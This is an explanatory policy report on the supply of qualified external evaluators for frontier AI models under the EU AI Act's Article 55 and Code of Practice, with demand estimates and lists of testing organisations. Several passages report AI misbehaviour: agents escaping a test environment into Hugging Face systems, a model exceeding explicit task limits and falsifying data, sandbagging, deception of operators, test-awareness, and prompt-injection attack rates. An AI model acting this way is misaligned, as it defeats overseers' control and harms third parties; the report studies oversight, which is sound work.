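# Are there enough qualified evaluators to test frontier AI models under the EU AI Act?

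## What do the EU rules ask of outside evaluators?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies in all 27 member states. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The chapter places duties on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers through its AI Office.

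Most providers have fairly light duties, mainly to document their models and respect copyright. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, including testing for dangerous capabilities, because the Act treats those models as a possible source of systemic risk.

### Which models fall into the systemic-risk class

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through the products that depend on the model.

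A model can enter the class in two ways under Article 51. It may have "high impact capabilities", which regulators assess with technical tools such as benchmarks. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Alternatively, the Commission may decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts.

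A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as a multiplication. Training a large model can take 10^25 of these operations, or ten million billion billion. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 operations, while ten thousand such chips working together without losses would need about twelve days. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of a training run of this size at tens of millions of euros.

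The threshold affects how many evaluators Europe needs, because every model above it starts out with the heavier duties. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under them, according to a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the rules, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The Commission can amend the threshold, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

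### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 contains the additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things;
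- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

The expectation that providers will hire outside evaluators for this work comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Article 55 does not require them to do so.

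### What signing the Code means, and who has signed

Independent experts wrote the Code over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure frontier models. Below, "the Code" means this chapter unless noted otherwise.

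A company that signs the Code agrees to follow its commitments and can then cite its adherence as evidence that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) offers signatories a smaller administrative burden and more legal certainty than proving compliance by other methods would. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

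In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several others are much smaller firms that seem unlikely to train a model above the threshold soon, so the number of signatories is a poor estimate of how many companies will be looking for evaluators. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore accepted the Code's rule on outside evaluation, but must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

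Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. Even so, the European Commission holds that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request), non-signatories must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission assesses whether they suffice. Meta could in principle argue that thorough internal testing is enough, but it is uncertain how the Commission would respond. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests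 for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, concluded from the AI Office's first formal questions that it expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the AI Office also measures non-signatories against the Code, and a company that had used no outside evaluators would have to explain why.

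### The rule on external evaluation

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. It can be as simple as a set of exam questions, or it can be a long exercise in which specialists try to get past the model's refusals, or a study that compares how far people get on a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code contains the main rule on who runs these tests. Signatories must test their models internally and also ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators test them. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so an outside test of a model's hacking ability does not satisfy it for biological weapons. A signatory is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one.

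Every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class has to assess four specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model could make it much easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or could increase the damage they do.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably, for instance because it deceives its operators or copies itself.
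- Cyber offence: the model could enable sophisticated attacks at large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also follow a structured process to identify any systemic risks their model poses beyond these four, and Appendix 3.5 applies to those too.

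An evaluator is adequately qualified when it meets three conditions. It needs significant expertise in the risk concerned, as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. It needs appropriate internal and external information security. If the work requires access to commercially confidential information, the evaluator must also have agreed to protect it.

The first condition is probably the hardest to meet, because few people have both kinds of knowledge it requires. A virologist who has never tested an AI model would not meet it, nor would a machine-learning engineer who knows nothing about virology, although an organisation could employ both. The Code does not define "significant" expertise, but its provisions on evaluation teams give some indications: a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience; a record of designing an evaluation method that other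 people use or that has passed peer review; or three years of work in a directly relevant field. In a young field, equivalent experience in a neighbouring one is enough. This matters for loss of control, where hardly anybody has had a long career.

Independence is a separate requirement. Under the Code's glossary, an independent external person or organisation does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for management, and is free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom. The definition does not appear to forbid a provider from paying its evaluator. An organisation that earned nearly all its income from one AI company would be a harder case, and the glossary does not set a share of income above which an evaluator counts as dependent.

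Appendix 3.5 also does not name a body that certifies evaluators. The signatory decides whether a candidate meets the conditions, and the AI Office can question the decision afterwards. This gives signatories some room to accept a weak evaluator or find fault with a competent one.

### Evaluators, auditors and the Scientific Panel

An evaluator tests a model and reports, for example, whether it could carry out a certain cyberattack. An auditor checks whether a company follows its procedures, such as running the tests its safety policy requires, having the right people approve a release, and keeping records. Discussions of AI oversight often use the two terms interchangeably, but an accounting firm might audit a company well without knowing how to test a model for help with nerve agents. Appendix 3.5 of the Code concerns evaluators. The Code also provides for a review of whether companies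 follow their procedures, at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, but signatories carry it out themselves.

The Scientific Panel advises the Commission, and providers cannot appoint it as their external evaluator. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission can also appoint independent experts when it decides to evaluate a model itself, under an implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Those experts work for the regulator, whereas the evaluators in Appendix 3.5 work under an agreement with the provider, as part of the provider's own case that its model is acceptably safe.

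### Dates and fines

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). This transition period covers a shrinking share of the models people use, because the leading companies replace theirs several times a year.

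The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to correct problems or reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with turnover of €100 billion could owe up to €3 billion. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently (European Commission, *Article 101*).

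The fine is for infringing the Act, and the Code is only one way to comply with it. It seems that a signatory could not be fined merely for skipping external evaluation without an exemption. But it would lose its simplest proof that it had met Article 55, and would have to show this to the Commission another way.

The AI Office began to use its powers within the month. Mätzler says the first formal requests for information were sent on 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients, although Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. By late November the Commission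 had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, according to a report that Uuk summarises.

In the same month, a group of civil society organisations, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. External evaluation is the part of the Code that comes closest to addressing this complaint, because someone other than the provider tests the model, but it can do so only where a competent outside evaluator is available.

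Article 55 and Appendix 3.5 place obligations on providers. Neither requires anyone to train evaluators, pay for them or set up an organisation that employs them. The closest Appendix 3.5 comes to public help is allowing small and mid-sized signatories to ask the AI Office for support. The rules thus presuppose a supply of qualified evaluators for each of four very different risks. Whether that supply exists, on the scale needed for the testing the Code calls for, depends on a small number of organisations, most of them outside the EU.

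## How much outside testing do the rules call for?

The Code sets no number of evaluators or hours of testing, so any figure is an estimate. The amount depends on how many providers have models in the systemic-risk class, how often each must assess them, how many risks they must cover, and how much work each assessment takes. The Code gives a reasonable idea of the first three, but the work per assessment is much harder to estimate and affects the answer at least as much as the others.

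The estimate below starts from the 5 to 15 providers that the drafting chairs had in mind when they wrote the rules on evaluation. Their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also suggests ways to keep the number down. For example, the Commission could consider thresholds based on what models can do, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Without such steps, the number of companies looking for evaluators could grow well beyond 15, and many of the newcomers would probably be smaller firms with weaker models.

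### What triggers a full assessment

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment at least once before placing a model on the market. It identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The rule on external evaluators applies to the model evaluations in this process. Signatories also run lighter tests during development, for example whenever training reaches a certain amount of compute, but these do not need an external evaluator.

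After release, a signatory must reassess the model if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include a serious incident or near miss, a material change in how people use the model, new abilities from further training or access to more tools, and a material improvement in testing methods. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

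A signatory must also give the AI Office an updated Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one for every risk.

Later assessments may be smaller than the first, since signatories need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. A company that gives its model better tools for writing and running code might have to redo the cyber tests but might be able to reuse its earlier manipulation tests. A provider with one leading model would probably need one or two full assessments a year, and one that releases a new leading model every few months could need four or more.

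### Models that need no outside evaluator

The exemption for similarly safe models removes part of this work. A signatory claims it one risk at a time, by comparing the new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it must have passed a full assessment that the signatory reported to the AI Office. The new model then has to meet these conditions:

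- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. Signatories can disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- Nothing else the signatory knows about the model suggests a material increase in risk.

The exemption will mostly cover the smaller, cheaper models that companies release alongside a flagship. It will rarely cover the flagship, because companies usually release a new flagship when it beats the old one on the same sorts of benchmark.

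The exemption may also help newcomers less. A signatory has to know the reference model in detail and have access to its parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The Code presumes that a signatory meets this condition for models it developed itself. But a company whose first large model passes the threshold in 2027 may have no earlier model of its own to use, and it cannot use a rival's closed model, even one that is plainly more capable. It would then need outside evaluators for all four specified risks. The exemption could therefore cover many of the hundreds of models that the chairs warned about if they come mainly from established companies, but probably few if they come from newcomers.

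A model can also lose its exemption if its reference model loses its status, perhaps because an incident shows that the reference model is more dangerous than its provider believed. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it skipped. Several models could rely on the same reference model, so a single incident might create a lot of testing at once.

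### Free access after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, applies after a model goes on the market. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version they sell and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Where the chain of thought (the reasoning that some models write out before they answer) is available, they must provide that too. Similarly safe models are also exempt from this requirement.

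Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not train their models on the evaluators' test runs without permission. They also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct, and they can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

The Code does not define an adequate number of evaluators. It also does not require signatories to pay them or to make sure that anyone uses the access, so the duty allows testing but does not create a fixed amount of work. University groups might use the free access, but it is little use to a specialist organisation already busy with pre-release tests unless that organisation has spare staff. The estimate that follows therefore leaves this duty out.

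### An illustrative estimate

If 10 providers each carry out two full assessments a year, and outside evaluators test for the four specified risks each time, that makes 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 external assessments a year, before any exemptions.

The Code entitles external evaluators to enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix bugs, run the tests and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. It does not set a team size, requiring only "adequate staffing" and allowing signatories to rely on the evaluator's own assurance. We assume four people per assessment, because each one needs both technical and subject expertise. Each assessment then takes 20 × 4 = 80 person-days, and 80 assessments take 6,400 person-days, or about 29 person-years if a full-time employee works 220 days a year.

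An assessment could take much more than the 80 person-days assumed above. On 16 November 2026, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, announced a pilot project with OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, the pilot will take 24 person-months, more than five times the assumed amount.

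The table shows how the total changes with the number of providers, the number of assessments and the size of each assessment. All the figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Case | Providers | Assessments per provider per year | External assessments (four risks) | Person-years, with four people for 20 days | Person-years, with six people for four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 1 | 20 | 7 | 40 |
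| Middle | 10 | 2 | 80 | 29 | 160 |
| High | 15 | 4 | 240 | 87 | 480 |

The middle case with long assessments needs nearly twice as many people as the high case with short ones, although the high case has three times as many assessments. So the depth of testing the AI Office comes to expect matters as much as the number of models in the class. Under the Code's wording, either a 20-day test by a small team or a four-month investigation could count as an external evaluation.

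The figure of 160 is probably too high as a prediction for all four risks. Apollo's pilot concerns loss of control, where evaluators want to see how a company trains a model and uses it internally. A study of whether a model helps people make a pathogen may need much less of this information, although it requires other work, such as recruiting participants. But for loss of control, two person-years may be too low. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Alex Meinke, who heads research at Apollo, the company regarded the pilot as limited to "one part of one model's training". If that is right, fully answering even one question about one model would take more work than six people can do in four months.

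The short-test figures also depend on other assumptions. Each additional systemic risk that providers identify adds 20 assessments to the middle case, or about 7 person-years. If one of each provider's two assessments concerned a smaller model that was exempt because it qualified as similarly safe, the middle case would fall to about 15 person-years.

The yearly totals also don't show peaks in demand. Providers need most of their testing shortly before a release, and they do not coordinate their release dates with evaluators. If five providers prepared to release models in the same month, they would need 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 people at once, compared with the middle-case estimate of 29 for the whole year. Evaluators would have to either employ people who are idle for part of the year or turn some providers away.

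The amount of testing depends heavily on the threshold. If 100 more models a year crossed it, did not qualify as similarly safe, and each needed one short assessment per risk, testing them would take about 145 person-years by the same arithmetic. Most of that work would go to models behind the frontier. This seems a poor use of scarce evaluators, and it supports the chairs' argument for updating the threshold.

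### Why embedded evaluation takes more labour

Until recently, outside testing usually meant that evaluators received access to a nearly finished model, ran their tests and reported the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm the company's safety claims or provide more evidence for them.

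In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission's AI Office defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for working this way because testing a finished model has three limits. Some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to a warning. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo sells evaluations of this kind and so has a financial interest in the argument, but these limits apply whoever does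 the testing.

All three make the work take longer. An evaluator who tests a finished model can reuse much of the last test and knows roughly how long it will take. An embedded evaluator has to learn how a particular company trains and monitors its models, read its logs and records, and interview its staff, and can reuse little of this at the next company. The amount of material also grows with the company's activity, which the evaluator does not control.

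The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident is an example of a small team facing this much material. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test left their test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Three outside researchers went to OpenAI to investigate, two of them from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do without human help. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site and eventually six, a total of 18 person-days, though they presumably did other work elsewhere.

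The team had so much to review that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described in its report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. AI tools may well reduce the number of people an assessment needs in future, but this evidence is a reason not to lower the estimates above by much.

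Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's work at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," in comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents and to leave some things unexamined. Krell works in an industry that sells audits, so he may be inclined to think companies need more of them. His comparison with banking is still useful, though. Large banks have resident teams of examiners, with rotating members and decades of experience to draw on.

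### Who else needs the same people

The Code is one of several sources of demand for outside testing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leading AI companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment. It warns that the promise might achieve little if evaluators have too few resources. Anthropic pledged first, followed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By mid-October, Anthropic had given a six-person METR team employee-level access.

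OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research and three other organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of most of the work, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports the later stages:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. It will publish two reports.
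- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against what the developers intended, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for doing well on tasks. A second assessment, of how well OpenAI's monitoring catches such behaviour, was still under discussion in November.
- **Transluce** will check whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough. In 2027, it plans to study how the company uses their results when it decides whether to release a model.
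- **Goodfire** will send specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, to monitor and debug training runs.

These projects do not all provide the same kind of oversight. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. The work might not count as an independent evaluation under the Code, but it still occupies people with rare skills whom another provider might have wanted.

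Critics say the access is much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The current limits weaken the evaluations, but if access expands, each team will have more systems, records and people to examine and will need more staff or more time.

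An open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asks for much more outside testing. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026, calls on every frontier AI company to embed several evaluation organisations, covering a range of risks, with the same level of access as highly privileged employees. For example, two teams of six working all year at each of ten companies would take 120 person-years, about four times the middle case with short assessments. The letter also asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. This would make their findings more credible, but it would rule out some of the firms that know these companies best.

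ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Other leading AI companies also signed the accord. If they meet it in the same way, they will be looking for similar teams at about the time the AI Office begins to examine how the Code's signatories apply it.

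If Apollo's pilot met the Code's standards, OpenAI could presumably use it as external evidence on loss of control. But OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they provide little evidence on chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence or manipulation. OpenAI and every other signatory would still need outside evaluators for those risks. A team that spends four months at one company is also unavailable to the others during that time.

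### The AI Office's interest in embedded evaluation

The AI Office may add to this demand. On 27 November 2026, it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. The European Commission asks what access evaluators should have, whether their work should be continuous, periodic or fixed-term, and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report. It also asks whether embedded evaluators need extra qualifications, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade them.

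Several of these choices would change the number of people needed. Continuous evaluation takes more staff than a visit every six months. The workshop may also discuss rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, which protect independence by limiting how long one person can stay close to a company. Both measures would require more people for the same amount of testing, while stricter qualification requirements would reduce the number who are eligible.

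The workshop creates no new duty, but the Code already requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art, and it gives a material improvement in evaluation methods as an example of grounds for updating a Model Report. If the AI Office came to see embedded evaluation as the state of the art for loss of control, signatories might need far more outside labour without any change to the Code's text, and some of that labour would go to models already on the market.

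## Who can test frontier models today, and where are they based?

At least nine organisations outside the AI companies have tested a frontier model for one or more of the Code's four specified risks, according to disclosures by developers and evaluators since 2025. Six are in the United States, two in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. None has its headquarters in the EU. Two are government bodies. The disclosures do not mention any of the nine testing for harmful manipulation.

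The real number is probably higher, because some companies use outside testers without naming them. It also depends on how strictly "qualified evaluator" is defined, and might range from dozens of organisations to only a handful.

### How the count changes with the definition

More than 70 organisations attended the AI Office's workshop on evaluating general-purpose AI models in December 2024, according to the European Commission. The Commission then brought research institutes, companies and government bodies together in a Network of Evaluators. Its members are those who agreed to join when they attended that workshop or another in April 2025. Members did some technical work at the April workshop, where they peer-reviewed outside assessments of AI models, according to *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But membership is weak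 evidence of competence, because nobody had to show that they could test a frontier model in order to join.

In June 2026, the AI Office looked for a smaller group to advise it on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. Applicants had nine days to respond. They needed either experience of high-quality evaluations of models with systemic risk or a strong record of writing about how such evaluations are governed, for example in prominent white papers. The office chose 20 organisations, and 19 took part in the workshop on 15 July. Twenty is a better guide to the size of the field than 70, but it is not a count of evaluators, because a think tank that has never run a test could have qualified and a busy testing firm might not have applied.

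The AI Office presented a proposed system at the workshop for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, describes the feedback as positive overall, with some questions and concerns. Participants asked the office to clarify the scoring and suggested criteria for judging financial and management independence. The Commission's summary mentions no pass mark or list of approved evaluators. It also describes the office's position as a current view that may change as the field develops.

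Under the Code, an evaluator is either adequately qualified or not. If evaluators were scored instead, the AI Office could ask a signatory why it chose a weaker one when a stronger one was available. Scoring could also considerably shrink the pool of evaluators, depending on how strictly the office scored expertise, security and independence.

The Code's most flexible criterion is expertise. Many university departments could qualify if the AI Office accepted any of the kinds of evidence the Code lists, but only roughly the nine organisations above would qualify if it expected evaluators to have tested frontier models before.

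The security requirement depends on how much an evaluator gets to see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators send questions to the model and read its answers, and the company tells them little else.
- At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information about it.
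- At the highest level, they have full access to the model's internals, can retrain it, and receive comprehensive information.

With the lowest level of access, an evaluator works through the company's interface and holds nothing that would let a thief copy the model. A university group with ordinary computer security could probably do this work. At the higher levels, a leak could reveal how the company built the model or how to get around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal protections can mostly address this risk, but a small organisation would have to pay for them. They consider the middle level suitable for releases with a significant jump in capabilities, and equate it with what the Code calls the state of the art. If the AI Office agreed, evaluators of most new flagship models would need fairly strong security.

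A strict reading of independence would probably hurt the most experienced evaluators more than others, because they have worked most closely with the companies. METR evaluated GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added that no other report on its site had needed such approval. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The Code's definition of independence should not disqualify anyone for a former job, but a rule that counted past employment would exclude much of the field.

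The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter proposes a stricter standard than the Code, under which evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR's GPT-5 report would not have met the condition on editorial control. Practice may be improving, since the letter cites METR's later work, from May 2026, as an early use of AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations.

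### Which outsiders have tested which models

OpenAI has named the most outside testers. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared how eight companies' practices matched the Code, including its rule on external evaluators. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it listed these organisations:

- **SecureBio** tested for biological risks, using both automated tests and specialists who tried to draw out dangerous answers.
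- **Pattern Labs**, now called Irregular, tested whether the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, attack simulated networks and evade detection.
- **METR** looked at whether the model could automate AI research, sabotage its developers' work or copy itself and operate outside their control.
- **Apollo Research** looked for covert and deceptive behaviour.
- **Gray Swan** and **FAR.AI** tried to get past the model's safeguards, including those against help with biological weapons.
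- **The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)** and the **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, as well as its safeguards.

Microsoft's red team also tested GPT-5. It is not among the nine organisations counted here, because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and has signed the Code.

OpenAI has continued to use several of these testers. Its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report that accompanies a release, lists cyber evaluations by Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI, and a test by Apollo for sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs below its ability. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, sometimes went beyond its task even when the limits were explicit, including by carrying out simulated supply-chain attacks. Apollo found that Astra falsified data much less often than the earlier GPT-5.6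 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in web pages or files could turn Astra against its user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5 percent with 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about security, but it does not clearly fall under any of the four specified risks.

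Anthropic's named testers have focused on loss of control. UK AISI and Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour in September 2025. A system card that Anthropic published in February 2026, apparently for Claude Opus 4.6, has sections on outside testing by UK AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that METR's testing supported its conclusion that Claude Mythos 5 was still much worse than Anthropic's engineers at AI research and development.

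UK AISI has also published some of its methods. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, each act as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. They tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the test from real use. Other evaluators can adapt these methods, which may help the field grow.

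Google discloses much less about its outside testers. It told the Future of Life Institute that outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for risks from autonomous systems, cyberattacks, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons and societal harms, but did not name them. The AI Agent Index, a survey on an MIT website, found the same for the Gemini app. Google had declined to confirm whether UK AISI took part. After British lawmakers complained, a spokesperson said that UK AISI and other outside testers test its models, including Gemini 2.5, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

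xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, again without names. The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, or for the models of DeepSeek and Alibaba. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had worked with a research body under China's industry ministry on what it called general safety issues. The comparison did not include Mistral, the French signatory.

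METR's frontier risk assessment of May 2026 partly fills the gap for Google and Meta. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined risks such as AI agents running in ways their developers did not intend, according to Business Standard. One evaluator can therefore work with several competitors at once, and a company that refused to sign the Code may still cooperate with an evaluator. However, the assessment concerns loss of control and does not cover the other three specified risks.

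Some of these tests might not satisfy the AI Office. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest continuous access any outsider had to GPT-5 before release was two to three weeks (10 to 15 business days), while the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example. OpenAI's staff were also using GPT-5 widely before outsiders finished testing it, which limited how much the tests could reduce risks from internal use.

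Even experienced evaluators can run out of time. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 but could not verify the final configuration after OpenAI said it had fixed a problem. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix.

Most of these examples date from before August 2026, when the Commission's power to enforce the rules began. Signatories may have named other evaluators in the Model Reports they give the AI Office, so the office could have a fuller list than the public does.

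### The evaluators by risk

The table gives the most recent test described above for each organisation and risk. An organisation appears more than once if it has tested for several risks.

| Specified risk | Organisation | Country | Type | Most recent test described above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | SecureBio | US | Non-profit | GPT-5, biological risks (2025) |
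| | FAR.AI | US | Non-profit | GPT-5, biological safeguards (2025) |
| | Gray Swan | US | Company | GPT-5, biological safeguards (2025) |
| | UK AISI | UK | Government | GPT-5, biological and chemical risks (2025) |
| | CAISI | US | Government | GPT-5, biological and chemical risks (2025) |
| Cyber offence | Irregular | Israel | Company | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
| | UK AISI | UK | Government | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
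| | CAISI | US | Government | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
| Loss of control | METR | US | Non-profit | Claude Mythos 5, AI research ability (2026) |
| | Apollo Research | UK | Commercial evaluator | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
| | UK AISI | UK | Government | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
| | Andon Labs | US | Company | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) |
| Harmful manipulation | None named | | | |

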